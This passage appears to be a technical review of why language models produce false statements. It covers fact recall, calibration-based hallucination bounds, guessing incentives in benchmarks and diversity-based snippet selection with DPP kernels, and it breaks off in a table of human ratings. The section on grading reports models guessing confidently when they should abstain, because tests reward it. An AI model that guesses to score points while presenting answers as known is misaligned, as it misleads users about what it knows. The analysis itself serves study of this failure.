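Small models lacked far more of the facts than large ones. The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's open model Gemma 3 had not encoded 85% of them, compared with 23% for the 27-billion-parameter version. In larger models, failures of recall made up a larger share of the errors.

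In models designed for it, thinking recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but did not know directly, and at most about 20% of the facts that it had not encoded. An effect this large is surprising because the questions require no chain of reasoning. A greater variety of guesses can't explain it, since the models answered correctly more consistently when they were thinking. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored, although it may derive some answers from related facts.

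The definitions create part of the gap between encoding and knowing, because a model with an independent 90% chance of passing each of the four questions would pass all four only 66% of the time. But even when only the direct questions counted, GPT-5 failed on 17% of the facts it had encoded, so a looser definition would still leave a substantial gap. Drawing the facts from Wikipedia is a more serious limitation, because developers probably favour it as training material and its facts are relatively prominent. Models could have encoded a much smaller share of facts from council minutes or the websites of small businesses.

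### Rare facts and reversed questions

Recall failed most often for facts from rarely visited articles and for reverse questions. The table covers only facts that the model had encoded, so missing knowledge doesn't affect the figures. "Popular" and "rare" facts are the top and bottom fifths, ranked by their articles' page views.

| Encoded facts recalled | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
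| Gemini 3 Pro, popular facts | 84.6% | 95.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, rare facts | 63.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5, direct questions | 82.9% | about 95% |
| GPT-5, reverse questions | 74% | about 93% |

Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.5% of the rare ones, a difference of 5 points. But the difference in recall between popular and rare facts was 21 points without thinking and 12.5 points with it.

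Calderon and colleagues find that today's strongest models have memorised most rare facts but can't reliably recall them. In 2023, Kandpal and colleagues and Mallen and colleagues, who built the PopQA question set, reported that models performed poorly on such facts, and researchers typically concluded that the models lacked the capacity to memorise them. That conclusion may still have been right about older models. Even now, Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters has encoded far fewer rare facts than popular ones.

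Berglund and colleagues had already named the difficulty with reverse questions the "reversal curse". A model that has learned "A is B" often can't answer a question that starts from B. One explanation was that models store the link in only one direction. Calderon and colleagues tested this with multiple-choice versions of their questions. In this format, reverse questions were easier than direct ones for nine models and about equally hard for the other four. They infer that the models store the link in both directions and fail only at producing the answer.

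That inference is uncertain because a multiple-choice question includes the missing name. A model could check each option in the direction it learned, from Oasis to the Boardwalk, without having any link from the Boardwalk back to Oasis. Thinking might help in the same way, if the model proposes bands and checks them one at a time. Under either explanation, the fact is in the weights, and the form of the question determines whether the model can use it.

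### Why training leads to false statements

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proves that a model that predicts text well will make some false statements even if all its training data are true. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) extends the proof to models that are given prompts and can give answers such as "I don't know". The result applies to base models, which have been trained to predict text (pretraining) but not yet trained to be assistants (post-training).

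The newer proof starts from a link between writing statements and judging them. Suppose a judge receives a mixture of statements. Half come from the training distribution and are true, and half are random draws from the set *E* of plausible falsehoods. Any language model can serve as the judge: it accepts a statement if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, where |*E*| is the number of falsehoods, and rejects it otherwise. If *V* is the set of valid statements, the share of the model's output that is false has this lower bound:

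$$\text{err}\;\ge\;2\,\text{err}_{\text{judge}}-\frac{|V|}{|E|}-\delta$$

The factor of two arises because the model produces any falsehood the judge accepts at least twice as often as that falsehood appears in the mixture. The judge accepts a falsehood only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|*E*|, and each falsehood's share of the mixture is 1/(2|*E*|).

When the judge rejects a true statement, the model has given it a low probability. The total probability that the model gives to all low-probability statements must roughly match their share of the training text. The true ones can account for at most |*V*|/|*E*| of that total, so the rest goes to false ones.

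This match is a weak form of calibration, and the term *δ* measures how far the model departs from it. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain. Pretraining pushes *δ* towards zero. If a model gave too much probability to its high-rated statements as a group, scaling down all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training makes such corrections.

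Some facts are impossible to judge from the training data. If a corpus doesn't contain someone's birthday, usually nothing else in it reveals the date. The judge is then wrong about half the time, no better than chance. At that rate, the bound puts the model's own error rate on such facts close to 100%.

To estimate how often a model meets such facts, the proof uses a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Remove one statement at random from a large corpus. If its fact appears nowhere else, the remaining corpus contains no trace of it, and the statement would have been new to a model that had read everything else. The share of statements whose fact appears exactly once, *s*, therefore estimates how often the next statement will contain a new fact. For *N* training statements and |*E<sub>c</sub>*| wrong answers to each question, this holds with a probability of at least 99%:

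$$\text{err}\;\ge\;s-\frac{2}{|E_c|}-\frac{35+6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}}-\delta$$

Suppose a corpus contains 100 million birthdays, and 20 million of them appear only once, so the fraction that appear once, *s*, is 0.2. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates. Two corrections are subtracted from *s*: 2/364, or about 0.005, and (35 + 6 × 18.4)/10,000, or about 0.015. A perfectly calibrated model must therefore give a false date at least 18% of the time.

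A rougher calculation gives almost the same result. About 20% of new questions will be about people whose birthday is missing from the corpus. A blind guess is wrong 364 times out of 365, so guessing on those questions gives wrong answers to 19.9% of all new questions. In a corpus of only 1,000 birthdays, the last correction would be greater than 2 and the bound would be useless.

Experiments confirm the trend but not a fixed ratio. Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, trained very simple models on 10,000 film records, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. The models predicted each item from the one before it. False output rose from about 0% to about 50% as the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%. The bound allows an error rate of half that share because the models also became less calibrated.

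Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models less calibrated by repeating training examples. Repeating as little as 5% of the examples reduced false statements by up to 40%, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. The repetition shifts probability towards facts that the model has seen and away from everything else. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, which increases the share of facts that appear only once.

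### How far the premises hold

The proof's first assumption is that the training data contain no errors. Real training data do contain errors, which strengthens the conclusion, because models reproduce some of the misconceptions and conspiracy theories in their corpora in addition to making the errors that the bound predicts.

The assumption that facts are arbitrary restricts the result much more. Kalai and Vempala require every unseen statement to be equally likely to be true, whereas many real facts follow patterns. If someone eats the same lunch every day, for example, a model can learn the habit. One version of the bound allows some unseen statements to be likelier than others, but it becomes weaker as the patterns become stronger. The bound gives no reason to expect errors in arithmetic or in facts that appear many times in the training data, such as the capitals of countries.

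Invented references to books and articles are among the best-known failures of language models, but the argument predicts few of them. Authors and publishers advertise their work, so most titles appear on several web pages. Kalai and Vempala suggest that the models may have too little capacity to store so many titles. The models may also store titles but fail to recall them, as Calderon and colleagues found for Wikipedia facts.

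The general bound is also useful only when false answers greatly outnumber true ones, as they do for dates, names and references. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so |*V*|/|*E*| is at least 1 and the bound no longer guarantees any errors. Kalai and colleagues prove a separate result for multiple-choice questions, where the error rate depends on how well the best model of a given type could tell right options from wrong ones.

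Calibration is the premise that post-training changes most clearly. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining, but less so after reinforcement learning. Losing calibration is not enough to prevent false statements, however, as Das and Srivastava (2026) show in *Innovation*. Let *U* be the set of statements outside the training data, *g*(*U*) the probability that the model gives to them, and *K* the largest possible number of facts. If all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, each has at most a *K*/|*U*| chance, and the expected rate of false statements is at least

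$$g(U)\left(1-\frac{K}{|U|}\right)$$

however well or badly calibrated the model is. This follows almost immediately from the assumption that nothing distinguishes unseen truths from unseen falsehoods, so it reveals little about facts that follow a pattern. An experiment by Das and Srivastava doesn't settle the matter. Their judges decided whether sentences from simple models could pass as customer reviews, not whether the sentences were true.

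None of this makes false statements inevitable, because a model can abstain when it is uncertain, as OpenAI explains on its research web page *Why language models hallucinate*. Kalai and colleagues describe a program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and answers "I don't know" to everything else. It never makes an error, but it is a poor predictor of text. Adding "I don't know" to the training data doesn't solve the problem during pretraining, because a good predictor learns how often people abstain in the text rather than learning to abstain when it lacks a fact itself. Even after post-training, models still often guess.

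### How grading rewards guessing

Most tests award one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model's best guess has a probability *p* of being right, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns none, so guessing scores higher however small *p* is. A model that guesses on 1,000 questions about birthdays it doesn't know can expect about 2.7 points and 997 false answers.

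A penalty of *L* points for a wrong answer changes this. Guessing is then worthwhile only if

$$p-(1-p)L>0,\quad\text{that is,}\quad p>\frac{L}{1+L}$$

With a penalty of 1, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. Penalties of 3 and 9 raise the threshold to 75% and 90%. With a penalty of 3, the birthday guesser can expect a score of about −2,989.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) found that nine of the ten influential tests they reviewed gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, grades answers to real user requests on a ten-point scale, and "I don't know" could score lower under its guidelines than a fair answer with factual errors.

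They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. One prompt contained only the question, and the other also included an instruction to guess if unsure, because only correct answers would earn credit.

| Model | Prompt | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | Question only | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Question only | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
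| o4-mini | Told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | Told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini answered more of the plain questions correctly than GPT-5-mini, but it also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models had to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its lower score on the plain questions therefore came from abstaining more often, not from a lack of knowledge.

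Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should state their scoring rules in the prompt, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

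The arithmetic shows that models have an incentive to guess, but not how much of the false text that incentive causes. Kalai and colleagues did not train models under different grading rules and compare them. Developers also don't always follow the incentive. OpenAI, for example, released GPT-5-mini even though it often abstains. The negative scores also indicate that models overestimate their chances of being right, and a new scoring rule corrects that only if developers train models to respond to it. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because when a search finds nothing useful, guessing still scores at least as well as admitting ignorance.

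### Longer passages and early errors

A test question usually calls for one fact, whereas a snippet may contain several, each of which can be false. If each of *n* claims has an independent probability *e* of being false, the probability of at least one false claim is

$$1-(1-e)^n$$

OpenAI reported that 3.7% of claims were false in biographies that gpt-5-thinking wrote without browsing. At that rate, a text with 30 claims has a 68% chance of containing at least one false claim. The same calculation roughly fits the answers about politics that Wilde and colleagues checked, in which 4.3% of claims were false. It predicts errors in 43% of responses with 13 claims, close to the highest rate they observed.

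Claims in a passage aren't independent, because the model computes each new word from all the text before it, including any false claims. If a model falsely writes that a ticket to the Ellery Ferry Museum includes a boat trip, its next sentence is likely to give a departure time for that nonexistent trip, an effect researchers call snowballing. Some openings have no true continuation, such as Kalai and Vempala's example, "The 15 Elves of San Salami are named". A model could only retract the opening, and people rarely leave such retractions in the texts that models learn from.

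Snowballing adds false claims to passages that already contain one. Suppose each of ten claims has a 2% chance of being false while all the earlier ones are true, and a 30% chance once any of them is false. About 18% of passages then contain an error, the same as without snowballing, but the average share of false claims rises from 2% to 4.4%. Shorter passages reduce this effect but contain less information.

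According to Kalai and Vempala, writing one word at a time does not in itself cause errors. A document's probability is the product of its next-word probabilities, so a perfect predictor would give a false document the same probability whether it generated the text word by word or all at once. Real models have limited computing power, however, and may begin a sentence without first computing whether it has a true ending.

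### Random sampling

A model can also give a wrong answer when it rates the right one highest, because most systems choose words partly at random. A setting called temperature, *T*, controls how much the choice favours likely words:

$$p_T(w)=\frac{p(w)^{1/T}}{\sum_v p(v)^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 1, the system chooses words according to the model's unadjusted probabilities. As the temperature approaches 0, it almost always picks the most likely word. Suppose a model gives three possible years probabilities of 60%, 25% and 15%. If the first year is correct, the error rate is 40% at a temperature of 1 and 19% at 0.5, and it approaches 0% as the temperature approaches 0. If the second year is correct, the same reductions in temperature raise the error rate from 75% to 86% and then towards 100%.

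A low temperature therefore helps only if the model's most probable answer is true. BERT-large often ranked the right word a little below first place. A selection method needs such lower-ranked answers among its candidates, and random sampling can supply them, but it also produces more false ones.

### Which errors scatter and which repeat

When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), even though the prompt asked for a date only if the model knew it. Its errors were more consistent when they asked it ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". It answered 2 or 3 every time, although there is only one.

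The difference depends on how the model's probability is distributed over the wrong answers. Two independent samples give the same wrong answer with probability

$$\sum_{w\,\in\,\text{wrong answers}}p(w)^2$$

If a model spreads its probability evenly over all 365 days, the probability that two independently sampled answers give the same wrong date is less than 0.3%. If it puts 60% on one wrong date, the probability is at least 36%. Agreement also depends on the number of possible answers. Two wrong answers to a yes-or-no question are always the same, whatever caused the errors.

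| Cause of the error | Pattern across samples |
|---|---|
| Fact missing from the training data, with many possible answers | Scattered, unless the model has a favourite guess |
| Random choice of an unlikely word | Scattered |
| False or outdated statement in the training data | Repeated |
| Poor representation of the problem, as in counting letters | Mostly repeated |
| Failed recall of a stored fact | Scattered or repeated |
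| Early error in a passage | Same pattern as the early error |

A model that learned a common misconception in training gives it a high probability every time, and does the same with the name of an official who has left office since then. Models also repeatedly miscount the letters in a word such as "DEEPSEEK" because they receive it as a few multi-letter tokens, not as separate letters. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 avoided this error by spelling out the word first.

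Failed recall is harder to classify because the wrong answers may vary or repeat. If no other answer stands out, the model's guesses vary. But a related answer may replace the right one, as when BERT-large ranked Rome above Florence as the birthplace of Francesco Bartolomeo Conti. Alansari and Luqman list confusion between entities as a typical cause of false statements that contradict known facts, and such confusion can produce the same wrong name each time. Calderon and colleagues recorded how often their models were wrong, but did not report whether the wrong answers were the same.

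Strong models often repeat their errors. In a further experiment with SimpleQA, Kalai and colleagues had the same four models answer each question twice and then judge whether their two answers were consistent. Judging by the models' scores, about a third of the wrong answers from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4 were consistent with the model's other answer, compared with about two thirds for Claude Opus 4.5. Claude also declined to answer about a third of the questions, far more than the others, so it probably withheld many uncertain answers that would have varied between attempts. If so, a model that abstains more makes fewer errors but repeats a larger share of them.

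## How diversity-based selection works

When a model answers the same question many times, its answers overlap, whether they are true or false. A system that samples many snippets therefore collects many near-copies, but a reply has room for only a few snippets. Diversity-based selection keeps snippets that are relevant to the conversation and different from one another.

### Why a pool needs thinning

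Yu and colleagues measured the overlap indirectly. They had InstructGPT write up to 20 documents per question by nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the smallest set of likely words whose probabilities add up to 95%. The table shows how often at least one document contained an acceptable answer.

| Questions with an answer in the first… | 1 document | 10 documents | 20 documents |
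|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, sampled documents | 65.1% | 81.6% | 83.8% |
| TriviaQA, DPR passages | 53.2% | 75.3% | 79.0% |
| NQ, sampled documents | 40.1% | 66.2% | 70.6% |
| NQ, DPR passages | 44.6% | 74.5% | 79.5% |

Extra documents helped less when a model generated them than when DPR retrieved them. On TriviaQA, this could be because the first generated document was already good, which left less room for improvement. That doesn't explain the result on NQ, where DPR's first passage was better than the first generated document and DPR still gained more from the other 19. Yu and colleagues found that the sampled documents varied in wording but tended to repeat the same knowledge.

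Majumder and colleagues' dialogue system retrieved 100 Yelp reviews for each turn of a conversation, or generated five snippets for every key phrase. It kept about five snippets in conversations about bookings and eight in those about Wikipedia topics. Each draft reply required five rounds of computation in the dialogue model, so drafting one for every candidate would have been slow.

Selecting snippets by relevance alone isn't enough, because near-copies of the best snippet are nearly as relevant as the original and would fill all the available places.

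### Maximal marginal relevance

The simplest remedy is a rule from web and document search called maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, introduced. It builds the selection one item at a time. If *R* is the pool, *S* the set of items chosen so far and *Q* the query, the next item is

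$$\arg\max_{D_i\in R\setminus S}\Big[\lambda\,\mathrm{Sim}_1(D_i,Q)-(1-\lambda)\max_{D_j\in S}\mathrm{Sim}_2(D_i,D_j)\Big]$$

The first term rewards similarity to the query, and the second penalizes similarity to the closest item already chosen. With λ = 1 the rule is an ordinary relevance ranking, and with λ = 0 it selects only for variety. Carbonell and Goldstein suggest starting a search with λ at about 0.3 to get an overview, then narrowing the query and raising λ to about 0.7. In a pilot test, four of five students chose MMR over a standard ranking for a search task.

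MMR compares a candidate only with its nearest neighbour in the selection. A snippet that repeats half of one chosen snippet and half of another gets a moderate penalty, although it adds nothing new. A determinantal point process (DPP) scores the selection as a whole, so it accounts for a candidate's combined overlap with several snippets.

### Determinantal point processes

A determinantal point process (DPP) assigns a probability to every subset of a pool and favors subsets whose members differ, so including one item makes similar items less likely to appear. Kulesza and Taskar (2012), in *Determinantal Point Processes for Machine Learning*, trace the model to quantum physics, where it describes particles that repel one another.

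Suppose a system has three snippets for the question about the fictional Ellery Ferry Museum:

- A: Entry to the museum is free.
- B: Visitors don't have to pay to get in.
- C: An adult ticket costs £12 and includes a boat trip.

The DPP needs a table of numbers called a kernel matrix, *L*, with one row and one column for each snippet. The diagonal entries measure how relevant each snippet is, and the other entries measure how similar each pair is. Here A is the most relevant, and A and B are close to each other:

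$$L=\begin{pmatrix}4&3.4&0.5\\3.4&3.61&0.5\\0.5&0.5&2.25\end{pmatrix}$$

To score a subset *Y*, the system keeps only the rows and columns of its members and computes the determinant of that smaller matrix, *L<sub>Y</sub>*. The probability of the subset is

$$P(Y)=\frac{\det(L_Y)}{\det(L+I)}$$

where *I* is the identity matrix. The denominator equals the sum of the determinants of all subsets (36.64 for these three snippets, counting 1 for the empty set), so the probabilities add up to 1. For a pair, the determinant is the product of the two diagonal entries minus the square of the entry they share:

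| Pair | Calculation | Determinant | Probability among pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 × 3.61 − 3.4² | 2.88 | 15% |
| A and C | 4 × 2.25 − 0.5² | 8.75 | 45% |
| B and C | 3.61 × 2.25 − 0.5² | 7.87 | 40% |

A and B are the two most relevant snippets, but because they are similar, their determinant is about four fifths smaller than the product of their relevance scores. A system that always picks the most probable pair picks A and C. A system that draws pairs at random in proportion to their determinants would still pick A and B about one time in seven.

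Each snippet can also be represented as an arrow whose squared length is its diagonal entry. The more similar two snippets are, the smaller the angle between their arrows. The determinant is the squared area of the parallelogram that two arrows span, or the squared volume of the corresponding solid for three or more. The arrows for A and B have lengths of 2 and 1.9 but are only 27° apart, so their parallelogram is thin. C's arrow is shorter, at 1.5, but it is 80° from A's, so the two span a much larger area.

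Adding snippet B to A and C lowers the determinant from 8.75 to 6.28. B's arrow has a squared length of 3.61, but its squared height above the plane of the other two arrows is only 0.72. Adding B multiplies the determinant by this squared height, so the determinant shrinks when the squared height is below 1.

Not every table of numbers can serve as a kernel. If the entry for A and B were 4 instead of 3.4, their determinant would be 14.44 − 16 = −1.56, and a probability can't be negative. No two arrows could produce such an entry either, because it would make A and B more similar than identical directions allow. A symmetric matrix rules this out if it is positive semi-definite, meaning that

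$$x^{\top}Lx\ge 0\quad\text{for every vector }x$$

This condition guarantees that no subset has a negative determinant.

Finding the subset with the largest determinant is the remaining difficulty. There are about 75 million ways to choose five snippets out of 100, and no known algorithm finds the best set quickly for every pool. Most systems therefore use a greedy search. They start with the most relevant snippet and repeatedly add the one that gives the largest determinant:

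$$j=\arg\max_{i\notin Y}\det\big(L_{Y\cup\{i\}}\big)$$

Choosing five candidates out of 100 this way requires computing 390 determinants after the first choice. In the example, the search starts with A. The determinant is 2.88 with B added and 8.75 with C added, so the search adds C.

Greedy search can miss the best set because it never removes an item it has already chosen. Suppose B and C had nothing in common and a relevance of 3.61 each, while A was at 45° to both. The search would still start with A and end with a determinant of 7.22, although choosing B and C would have given 13.03.

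### The kernel in the dialogue experiment

Majumder and colleagues filled their kernel with estimates from GPT-2. The basic quantity is pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable one text becomes after another. The relevance of a snippet *k<sub>i</sub>* to the conversation so far, *H*, and the redundancy of two snippets are

$$\mathrm{REL}_i=\log\frac{p(H\mid k_i)}{p(H)},\qquad \mathrm{RED}_{ij}=\log\frac{p(k_j\mid k_i)}{p(k_j)}$$

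and the entries of the kernel are

$$L_{ii}=\mathrm{REL}_i^2,\qquad L_{ij}=\beta\,\mathrm{RED}_{ij}^2$$

In the museum example, snippet A's entry of 4 corresponds to a relevance of 2, which means that GPT-2 assigns the conversation a probability about 7.4 times as high after A as without it. C's entry of 2.25 corresponds to a factor of about 4.5. PMI can detect that "free" and "don't have to pay" are related, which a count of shared words would miss.

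Squaring a score discards its sign. If a snippet made the conversation 7.4 times *less* probable, its relevance would be −2 and its diagonal entry would again be 4. As written, the kernel therefore scores a badly fitting snippet as highly as an excellent one. It also counts two snippets that make each other very improbable as near-copies. Strongly negative scores may be rare in a pool built from the conversation's own key phrases, but the formula allows them.

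Squared PMI scores don't guarantee a positive semi-definite kernel, so Majumder and colleagues scaled the off-diagonal entries by β until the kernel met that condition. The scaling also changes how much variety counts. At β = 0, the determinant is the product of the relevance scores, and the DPP ranks by relevance alone. If the museum entries above are for β = 1, any value below about 0.69 makes A and B the winning pair. One β applies to the whole matrix, so a few snippets whose scores break the condition could weaken the penalty on repetition for the entire pool.

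GPT-2 computes every entry in the matrix from the wording of the snippets and the conversation, so the calculation doesn't measure whether a snippet is true. If the museum did charge £12, making C true and A and B false, the matrix would be the same and the method would still take A and C. The system's only direct measure against false text was a classifier that discarded generated snippets before selection if it judged them inappropriate and misleading. It was trained on dialogue responses that people had labelled as either useful or inappropriate and misleading. Human raters found a higher factual share after selection, but that rise can't come from the kernel measuring truth.

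### Generating different snippets instead

Selection can't add anything to a pool, so Yu and colleagues tried to make the pool itself more varied. Their method uses the questions in a training set to build a different prompt for each document:

1. The model writes one document for every training question, or BM25 retrieves one.
2. GPT-3 turns each pair of question and document into a vector of 12,288 numbers, and a standard algorithm, k-means, sorts the vectors into as many clusters as the system needs documents.
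3. For each cluster, the system draws five pairs at random, places them in a prompt as examples and adds the new question. The model writes one document from each prompt.

Examples from different clusters should lead the model to address different aspects of the question. Nobody specifies these aspects, and Yu and colleagues justify the method by its results.

They tested it by measuring answer coverage, the share of a question's acceptable answers that appear somewhere in the documents. Many questions have several acceptable answers (an average of 2.39 in WebQ), so this measure is stricter than checking whether at least one appears.

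| Source of ten documents | NQ | TriviaQA | WebQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPR | 67.9% | 67.3% | 58.8% |
| Google | 57.9% | 72.0% | 54.2% |
| Nucleus sampling from one prompt | 56.6% | 74.5% | 59.8% |
| Ten prompts written by people | 57.4% | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| Clustering prompts | 61.7% | 76.5% | 62.1% |

The clustering prompts beat the other two ways of generating documents on every dataset, though DPR still did better on NQ. They also raised the reader model's exact-match score by an average of 2.2 points over sampling. When Yu and colleagues drew the five examples from the entire training set instead, the average was already 1.2 points above sampling, so about half of the gain came from having varied examples in the prompt and the rest from the clusters.

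These figures measure coverage, not what share of the documents is factual. A more varied pool might even contain more false statements, because the model has to generate answers other than its most probable one.

Yu and colleagues examined 100 NQ questions and found 12 for which no generated document contained the correct answer. They attributed eight of these failures to hallucination. For example, InstructGPT was asked who died in the first episode of *Stranger Things* and wrote that a monster killed Will Byers, but the correct answer was Benny Hammond.

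### Kernels that learn which passages belong together

Later designs keep the determinant but change what the kernel measures, partly because selecting for variety alone can discard useful text. In *Scaling DPPs for RAG*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested DPPs on news questions that require two to four separate pieces of evidence. A retriever supplied 20 chunks, and the selection method kept ten or four. In some tests, a reranker, a model that scores each chunk against the question, supplied the relevance scores. The table shows how much of the necessary evidence was in the chunks when the method kept four, using the strongest of the four retrievers tested.

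| Selection method | Without reranker | With reranker |
|---|---|---|
| Highest scores | 45.3% | 62.9% |
| Plain DPP | 20.5% | 48.3% |
| ScalDPP | 59.4% | 69.1% |

The plain DPP found less than half as much evidence as an ordinary ranking. Without a reranker, its kernel contained only similarities between chunks, so nothing in it favored relevant ones. The DPP also did worse than an ordinary ranking when the kernel included the reranker's scores. Pieces of evidence for the same question are often similar, and a DPP penalizes that similarity as redundancy. With one of the retrievers, for questions that needed two chunks, the correct pair had a determinant of 0.74, while the highest determinant for a wrong pair was 0.85.

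ScalDPP, the method that Sun and colleagues propose, trains the kernel to reverse that order. A small added network, which is active only during selection, transforms the vectors that represent the chunks. Training penalises it whenever any wrong set *Y′* of the same size has a larger determinant than the correct set *Y*:

$$\text{loss}=\max\Big(0,\;\max_{Y'}\det(L_{Y'})-\det(L_Y)\Big)$$

After training, the two determinants were 0.998 and 0.33. ScalDPP found more evidence than the ordinary ranking in most comparisons, though with a reranker and ten chunks it did slightly worse for two of the four retrievers. The training labels marked which chunks were necessary to answer a question. The network therefore learned which chunks complement each other, and a false chunk that completed a chain of evidence would score as well as a true one.

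### A penalty for contradictions

Li, Hu and Wan (2024), in *SMART-RAG*, built a kernel that takes account of contradictions. Their system retrieves 50 documents, splits them into sentences, keeps the 30 most relevant and selects five. A language inference model estimates the probability *C<sub>ij</sub>* that two sentences contradict each other, averaged over both orders. That probability adjusts the similarity of the pair, *s<sub>ij</sub>*:

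$$K_{ij}=s_{ij}\,e^{-\gamma(1-C_{ij})}$$

The system then multiplies each entry by the relevance of the two sentences. If the sentences certainly contradict each other, the exponential is 1 and their similarity does not change. Otherwise, the exponential is smaller and lowers the similarity that the DPP uses. For example, if γ is 0.7, the similarity is 0.9, and each sentence's relevance and similarity to itself are 1, the determinant for two sentences is 0.19 if they contradict each other and 0.80 if they agree.

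The formula works by reducing the penalty on sentences that agree, so it also lets in more repetition. It barely penalizes contradictions between sentences with different wording. At a similarity of 0.3, the determinant is still 0.91 even when the contradiction is certain. The adjustment can also make the kernel invalid. Suppose two sentences say that a museum opens on Mondays and a third says it doesn't, with a similarity of 0.95 between every pair. At γ = 0.7, the determinant of the three is about −0.18. Li and colleagues' proof that this can't happen relies on a property of the matrix exponential, but their kernel applies the exponential to each entry separately.

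Tests of the design used Llama 3 8B as the reader and 500 examples from each of five datasets. The datasets include HotpotQA, whose questions require several passages, and FM2, a set of claims that players of a game wrote to mislead one another.

| Selection method | NQ | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | FEVER | FM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 21.6 | 38.0 | 30.4 | 84.2 | 67.3 |
| MMR | 20.4 | 36.6 | 27.5 | 78.2 | 66.5 |
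| Relevance only | 25.1 | 48.9 | 38.8 | 91.1 | 72.0 |
| DPP, diversity only | 23.2 | 37.8 | 31.3 | 78.4 | 66.3 |
| DPP, relevance and diversity | 25.1 | 49.9 | 40.5 | 92.3 | 74.3 |
| DPP, with contradictions | 25.9 | 49.3 | 40.8 | 93.5 | 75.6 |

Relevance mattered most. A DPP that used only diversity did much worse than ranking by relevance alone, and the best settings gave relevance at least 70% of the weight. MMR scored below random choice on all five datasets, which is surprising for a method that includes relevance. Its scores are close to those of the diversity-only DPP, so its setting probably gave diversity too much weight.

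The contradiction term raised scores by 1.2 and 1.3 points on the two sets of claims and lowered them by 0.6 on TriviaQA. These differences amount to three to seven examples out of 500, and Li and colleagues chose γ separately for each dataset, so the gains could be partly due to chance.

Two statements that contradict each other can't both be true, but the kernel doesn't indicate which one is false. If there is room for only one of "Entry to the museum is free" and "An adult ticket costs £12", the method selects the more relevant sentence, whether or not it is true.

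### A score for each source

A third change gives every source a reliability score. In *Reliability-Aware Determinantal Point Processes for Robust Informative Data Selection*, Sarlak and Razi (2026) consider systems in which a selected item may turn out to be unusable. They focus mainly on lost or corrupted data, for example in networks of self-driving cars, but also mention off-topic passages and misleading text from models that hallucinate.

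Let α<sub>i</sub> be the probability that source *i* delivers something usable. The obvious approach is to maximise the expected logarithm of the determinant, but that fails immediately. A missing item leaves a row of zeros in the matrix, so the determinant is 0 and its logarithm is minus infinity. If even one item has any chance of failing, the expected value is minus infinity too, and all such sets look equally bad. Sarlak and Razi avoid this by letting a failed item keep a small weight ε. The score of a set *Y* then separates into two parts, where *G* is the matrix of similarities:

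$$\log\det(G_Y)+\sum_{i\in Y}2\big[\alpha_i\log(1+\varepsilon)+(1-\alpha_i)\log\varepsilon\big]$$

The first part rewards variety and the second rewards dependable sources. The choice of ε determines how much they count relative to each other. With ε = 0.1, replacing a source that is usable 65% of the time with one that is usable 95% of the time counts as much as multiplying the determinant by 4.2. With ε = 0.01, the same replacement counts as much as multiplying it by about 16.

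The system doesn't need the reliabilities in advance. It records whether each selected item was usable, updates its estimates and rates sources it has rarely tried optimistically. In principle, "usable" could mean "true", provided that someone checks the snippets after each round. The system would then learn which models, prompts or websites often produce false statements. But it gives every statement from the same source the same score. If every snippet in a pool comes from one model and the system treats that model as a single source, the second part of the formula is identical for all sets of the same size, so the choice between those sets depends only on variety.

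## Whether diversity-based selection removes false snippets

None of the kernels described so far measures truth, yet Majumder and colleagues found that a much larger share of generated snippets were factual when a DPP chose them than when they were chosen at random. The result comes from one small table of human ratings. The percentages are now of historical interest because the model was GPT-2 large, released in 2019 with 774 million parameters, but the question of whether a preference for variety can favour true statements applies to any model.

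### The 2022 experiment

The system, called POKI, was designed to make a chatbot's replies more specific. An existing dialogue model drafted a reply, and a program extracted key phrases of one to four words from the conversation and the draft. The system had nine prompts into which it could insert a phrase, including these:

- [phrase] is famous for …
- My friend says that [phrase] is: …
- Here are some reviews about [phrase]: …

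GPT-2 large continued the prompts by nucleus sampling and produced five candidates for each key phrase. Given "fun things around Cambridge", for example, it generated text about museums and riverside trails.

The retrieved snippets came from 8.6 million Yelp reviews of local businesses. The system used TF-IDF to pick the 100 reviews most similar to the conversation and the draft reply. Some of the test conversations were about booking restaurants, hotels and trains, for which reviews are a sensible source. The others came from Wizard of Wikipedia, and the system searched Yelp reviews for these too, even when the topic was something like science fiction.

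People then rated 200 snippets for relevance and factual correctness.

| Source | Relevant, random choice | Relevant, DPP | Factual, random choice | Factual, DPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
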